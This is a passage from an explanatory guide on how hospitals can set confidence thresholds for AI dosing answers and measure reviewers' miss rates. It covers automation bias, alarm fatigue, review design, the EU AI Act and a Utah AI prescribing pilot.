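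The other remedy is to refuse to answer. In the earlier example with separate thresholds for referral and refusal, a refusal cost 10 units, and a referral cost 5 if the answer was correct and 15 if it was wrong. If pharmacists miss 30% of errors, the expected cost of a referral rises to 5 + 37(1 − *p*).

| Cheapest choice | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who miss 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | above 0.944 | above 0.921 |
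| Refer | 0.50 to 0.944 | 0.865 to 0.921 |
| Refuse | below 0.50 | below 0.865 |

Most of the confidence scores that no longer lead to referral now lead to refusal. The system used to send the antibiotic answer, with a confidence of 0.72, to the pharmacist. It should now withhold that answer, and the nurse should use the handbook instead. This holds only as long as the handbook is a good alternative.

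Reviewers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If they do this to a share *k* of the correct answers they check, the threshold becomes

*p* > (1 − *m* − *c*/*L*) / (1 − *m* + *k*)

With *m* at 30%, a *k* of only 2% lowers the threshold from 0.929 to 0.903, because correct answers are common near the threshold. If checks are free and reviewers make mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers, the formula reduces to referring an answer only when the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right.

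### What referral achieved in applied studies

Moon, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, calculated how reviewers' mistakes would affect the results of a system that interviews children and then judges whether there are signs of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse. The system refers uncertain sessions to a human counsellor. A session counts as correct only if all four judgements are right. The test used 321 sessions from Korean counselling records.

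| Sessions referred | Counsellors always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 5.6% | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| 43.6% | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.903 |
| 53.6% | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| All | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

If counsellors are right 80% of the time, referring the 18 sessions the model is least certain about improves accuracy, but referring more than half of all sessions gives a worse result than the model alone. The counsellors help with the first 18 because the model judged only 10 of them correctly. It judged about 132 of the next 154 correctly, or 86%, so referring those sessions lowers accuracy.

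Moon and colleagues assumed the counsellors' accuracy in this table rather than measuring it, and they applied the same figure to every referred session. Overall accuracy also counts a missed case of abuse the same as a false suspicion, so a child-protection service might accept lower overall accuracy to miss fewer cases.

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) warn that if people and models find the same questions hard, experts will make more errors on the questions referred to them than on ordinary ones. But their experiment assumes an expert who answers instantly and is always right. It used 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark and referred those on which a model reasoned longest. For Qwen3, referring 7.5% of the problems cut the error rate on the rest from 2.8% to below 1%. For DeepSeek R1, referring up to 20% cut it from 5.8% to about 3%. OpenAI's o3 didn't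 improve.

For Qwen3, those figures imply that about 12 of the 38 referred problems had wrong answers. If the expert got 80% of the 38 right, about 10 of the 500 final answers would be wrong, compared with 14 from the model alone, so most of the apparent gain would disappear. Zellinger and Thomson suggest choosing experts by testing them only on questions that the models find hard. This is good advice for hospitals too, because a pharmacist who is quick and accurate on routine doses may not be the right person to review the flagged ones.

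Referral also achieves little if the confidence score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which drugs older emergency patients might stop taking. The model checked 626 medications for 92 patients against published criteria. It was good at finding the criteria that concerned a given drug, but when it recommended stopping a drug, it was right only 47% of the time. In one case it suggested stopping a blood thinner in a patient with a recent clot.

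Referring low-confidence recommendations to a reviewer helped only slightly. GPT-4o's confidence never fell below about 54%, and most scores were high even when the recommendation was wrong. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its errors would be hard for a reviewer too, because many depended on complicated exceptions or on facts missing from the record. Two medical students who applied the same criteria to 75 medications often disagreed about which to stop, with an agreement score of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two senior physicians scored 0.745 when they judged cases on which the model and a student had differed.

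### When reviewers follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it. It makes *m* larger than you would expect from a reviewer's unaided ability, because the reviewer sees the model's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

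| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If pharmacists missed errors as often as the very experienced radiologists did, the strict setting would stop only 43% of the model's errors, instead of 95%. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so the figures may not apply to a working product or to drug doses. But the ten correct suggestions at the start reasonably resemble everyday use of a good model, which is right often enough that people stop doubting it.

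Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions and then saw a language model's answers with their sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

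The results behind this average varied widely depending on the sources. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so the cases with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, the result suggests a risk for a hospital that adds handbook links to its answers. A pharmacist may treat a link to the right page as proof that the dose is right for this patient, which it isn't.

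Two studies report much lower rates of harm, but they measure it as a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI's advice was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 observations, or 0.6%. A hospital needs to know the share of wrong answers that lead to harm, which can be much higher. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers follow it in half of those, *m* is 50%, even though only 5% of all assessments end in harm.

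Time pressure may make the bias more harmful without making it more common. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave in to wrong advice about equally often with and without a time limit, but their final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

People who know that a model is fallible can still do worse than the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people check an older OpenAI model's answers to questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and they could question it freely. Their final answers were 71% correct, compared with 75% for the model. They had little knowledge of the subjects, unlike a pharmacist checking a dose. In a second experiment, participants became more confident in a model's answers after searching the web, even when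 the answers were wrong.

### Long queues, rare errors and false reassurance

Alarm fatigue sets in when people receive so many needless warnings that they stop giving them proper attention. It is well known in hospitals, where the software doctors use to order drugs issues safety alerts. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were justified, which is part of the problem, because people who get used to dismissing false alarms find it hard to stop when an alarm is real.

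A stricter threshold can therefore raise both *m* and the number of flags. Suppose pharmacists miss 10% of errors when they receive 105 flags, 20% with 260 and 45% with 455.

| Per 1,000 answers | Lenient | Threshold 0.80 | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted without review | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 6 | 16 | 43 |
| Errors that staff use | 46 | 36 | 48 |

In this example, the strict setting protects patients least and takes the most work. It would protect them better than the 0.80 threshold only if the pharmacists missed fewer than about a third of the errors sent to them. These miss rates are invented, so a hospital should measure its own at the workload it plans to give its pharmacists.

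Better models may make review harder. With 2% of answers wrong, only about one in 20 answers flagged by the strict setting is wrong. In visual search experiments, people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, defined as 10% of cases or fewer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this effect from airport security and breast cancer screening. Checking a dose differs from searching an image, but a pharmacist who has just approved 30 correct doses in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

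Their own experiment found a different problem. They asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies, all referred by an AI system, into smooth and not smooth. Some people saw equal numbers of each kind, and others saw a 90/10 split. Those who saw the uneven split did worse on the common kind. People correctly identified 62% of smooth galaxies when 90% of the galaxies were smooth, compared with 72% when half were. After a long run of the same answer, they seemed to expect a change and wrongly switched to the other answer.

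If pharmacists behave like the volunteers, they will wrongly change some right answers when most of the queue is correct, which raises *k*. If they behave like airport screeners, they will miss the rare errors, which raises *m*. Neither outcome is certain, because pharmacists have far more training than the volunteers, who got no feedback on their answers. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of right and wrong answers may be uneven, which costs nothing.

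Unflagged answers can also do harm if staff assume that no warning means someone has checked them. Suppose a careful nurse who looks over every answer would catch half of the model's 100 errors, so that 50 get through without a detector. The hospital then adds a detector at the lenient setting, and the nurse stops checking. The 40 errors that the detector accepts all get through. The pharmacists review the other 60 and miss 30% of them, which lets through another 18. The total is 58 errors, compared with 50 before the hospital had a detector.

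With the strict setting, it would be 33.5 even if the nurse never checked anything, so a strict threshold gives some protection against false reassurance. The hospital should also avoid marking accepted answers with a green tick or the word "verified", because the detector only estimated that they were probably right.

### What makes review better

A common remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the model's answer. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tried this with 20 biomedical researchers who weren't specialists in spinal disorders. The participants judged the 30 spinal scan reports that a language model was least certain about. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its reasons for and against a diagnosis and could change their minds. All 20 became more accurate, and how often they changed their minds depended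 on whether the model was right.

The study had no comparison group that saw the model's answer first, so it can't show how much answering first contributed. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, the participant moved on to the next report. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but when the model was wrong, they gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI didn't automatically do better than the AI alone.

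Judging first at least leaves a record of what the pharmacist thought before seeing the model's dose. A hospital could send the pharmacist only the nurse's question and have software compare the two doses. If they match, the nurse gets the answer, and if they differ, a second pharmacist reviews them. Working out a dose takes longer than confirming one, so each review might cost perhaps 15 units instead of 5. For 455 flags, that adds 4,550 units and prevents at most the 28.5 errors that ordinary review would miss. The extra work is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 160 units, so the hospital should reserve it for drugs such as chemotherapy, where a wrong dose does great harm.

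Reviewers may also need better information about when to doubt the model. In a controlled study of 272 participants, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy didn't improve participants' decisions. Showing how it had done on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Participants didn't report understanding the system any better, so a hospital should judge such a display by reviewers' decisions, not their opinion of it. For example, a pharmacist might see that the model had been wrong on 6 of the last 20 questions about this antibiotic in patients with kidney failure. The hospital already has the data, because its pharmacists grade answers to set the threshold.

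Showing reviewers arguments for both sides may also help. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their participants the model's argument for each of the two possible answers. This produced no clear overall gain, but those participants were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. That trade could be worthwhile for a hospital, since the purpose of review is to catch errors.

None of these methods has enough evidence for a hospital to assume a value of *m*. The hospital can measure it directly by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the pharmacists miss. If they miss 30 of 100, the true miss rate is probably between 21% and 40%. Planting errors also makes errors more common in the queue, which may keep reviewers more alert. The planted errors should copy real ones that the model has made, because obvious ones, such as a tenfold overdose, would make the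 pharmacists look better than they are. The software must stop every planted answer from reaching the wards. The hospital can also use correct answers in the same queue to measure how often reviewers change a right dose to a wrong one.

### Oversight in law and in practice

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A dosing assistant would probably count as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale.

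The Act's original timetable applied these duties from August 2026 to the sensitive uses it lists, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so a hospital should confirm which date applies to its system. The Act doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. A hospital would have to measure how many errors its pharmacist misses to show that the oversight is effective, even if naming a pharmacist who can stop the system may look like compliance.

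A pilot program in Utah that began on October 5, 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The program relaxes human review in stages, based on the number of patients treated (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
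| 101 to 500 | reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | checks a weekly sample |

Because these stages don't depend on the AI's confidence in a prescription, the physician also sees confidently wrong decisions that a threshold would let through. But these are small samples for judging safety. If the physician found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and if there were none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error, and the experiments on automation bias make that doubtful.

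The pilot also limits the possible harm by restricting the AI to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. For these drugs, a weekly sample may be enough. A hospital assistant that advises on injections and chemotherapy would need more protection after its 500th patient. It could begin as Utah did, with a pharmacist checking every answer, and then move to a threshold with regular audits of the accepted answers.
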